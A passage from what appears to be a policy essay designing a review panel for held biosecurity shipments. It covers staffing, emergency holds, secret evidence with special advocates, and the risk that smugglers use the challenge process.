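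If a veterinary college wins its challenge, the next college's order will still score 74 and be held. The treaty could therefore require the delegates to reconsider a criterion whenever the panel overturns more than half of the challenged holds based on it. For example, if the panel has released orders from nine out of ten veterinary colleges, the delegates might decide to ignore growth medium when the buyer has a license to make vaccines.

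The design wouldn't need a large staff. If customers challenge 60 of the 300 holds each month and three panel members each spend a day on every challenge, the work takes 180 person-days a month, or nine full-time staff.

### Delay, secrets and abuse

In this design, inspectors hold the shipment before any hearing, so the hearing doesn't give a real attacker time to strike. Both the European Court of Justice and Judge Lin accepted acting first and hearing the challenge later when a warning would defeat the purpose, as when the owner of a bank account could empty it. The hold expires because the college bears the delay.

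Sometimes a hold won't be enough, for example if inspectors believe that a laboratory is about to release a virus and want to destroy its samples. One panel member could be on call day and night to approve such measures. If nobody answers within an hour, the inspectors could act and justify themselves the next day. They might claim urgency too often, so the panel should publish how often they do. The design can't help much with an airstrike on a datacenter or a pivotal act, since no later ruling can undo either.

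Secrets are harder to protect. The network can publish only general criteria, so that smugglers can't tailor their orders to the exact scoring, and let the panel examine that scoring in private. Since the late 1990s British courts have used special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who contest secret evidence on a suspect's behalf. Once they have seen the evidence, they generally can't discuss the case with the suspect, so they may never learn that he has an innocent explanation. The network should therefore have to tell the college at least the gist of any tip it relies on. Each extra reader also makes a leak a little more likely, and an intelligence service may refuse to share a source with anyone. The network would then have to show the reviewers the evidence or do without it, the same choice the 2013 Kadi ruling gave the EU.

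Real attackers can also use the right to challenge. Suppose 3 of the 300 shipments held each month are for weapons, all three buyers challenge, and the panel wrongly releases 5% of such shipments. It would then release about two dangerous shipments a year. If follow-up visits catch nine out of ten of these in time, one would succeed every five or six years. The true figure would probably be lower, because many smugglers wouldn't challenge if they had to give an address and let inspectors in, but it wouldn't be zero. If one of these weapons could end civilization, even one success would be too many. The delegates could then require a visit before every release instead of after it, which would delay the college's centrifuge by perhaps another week.
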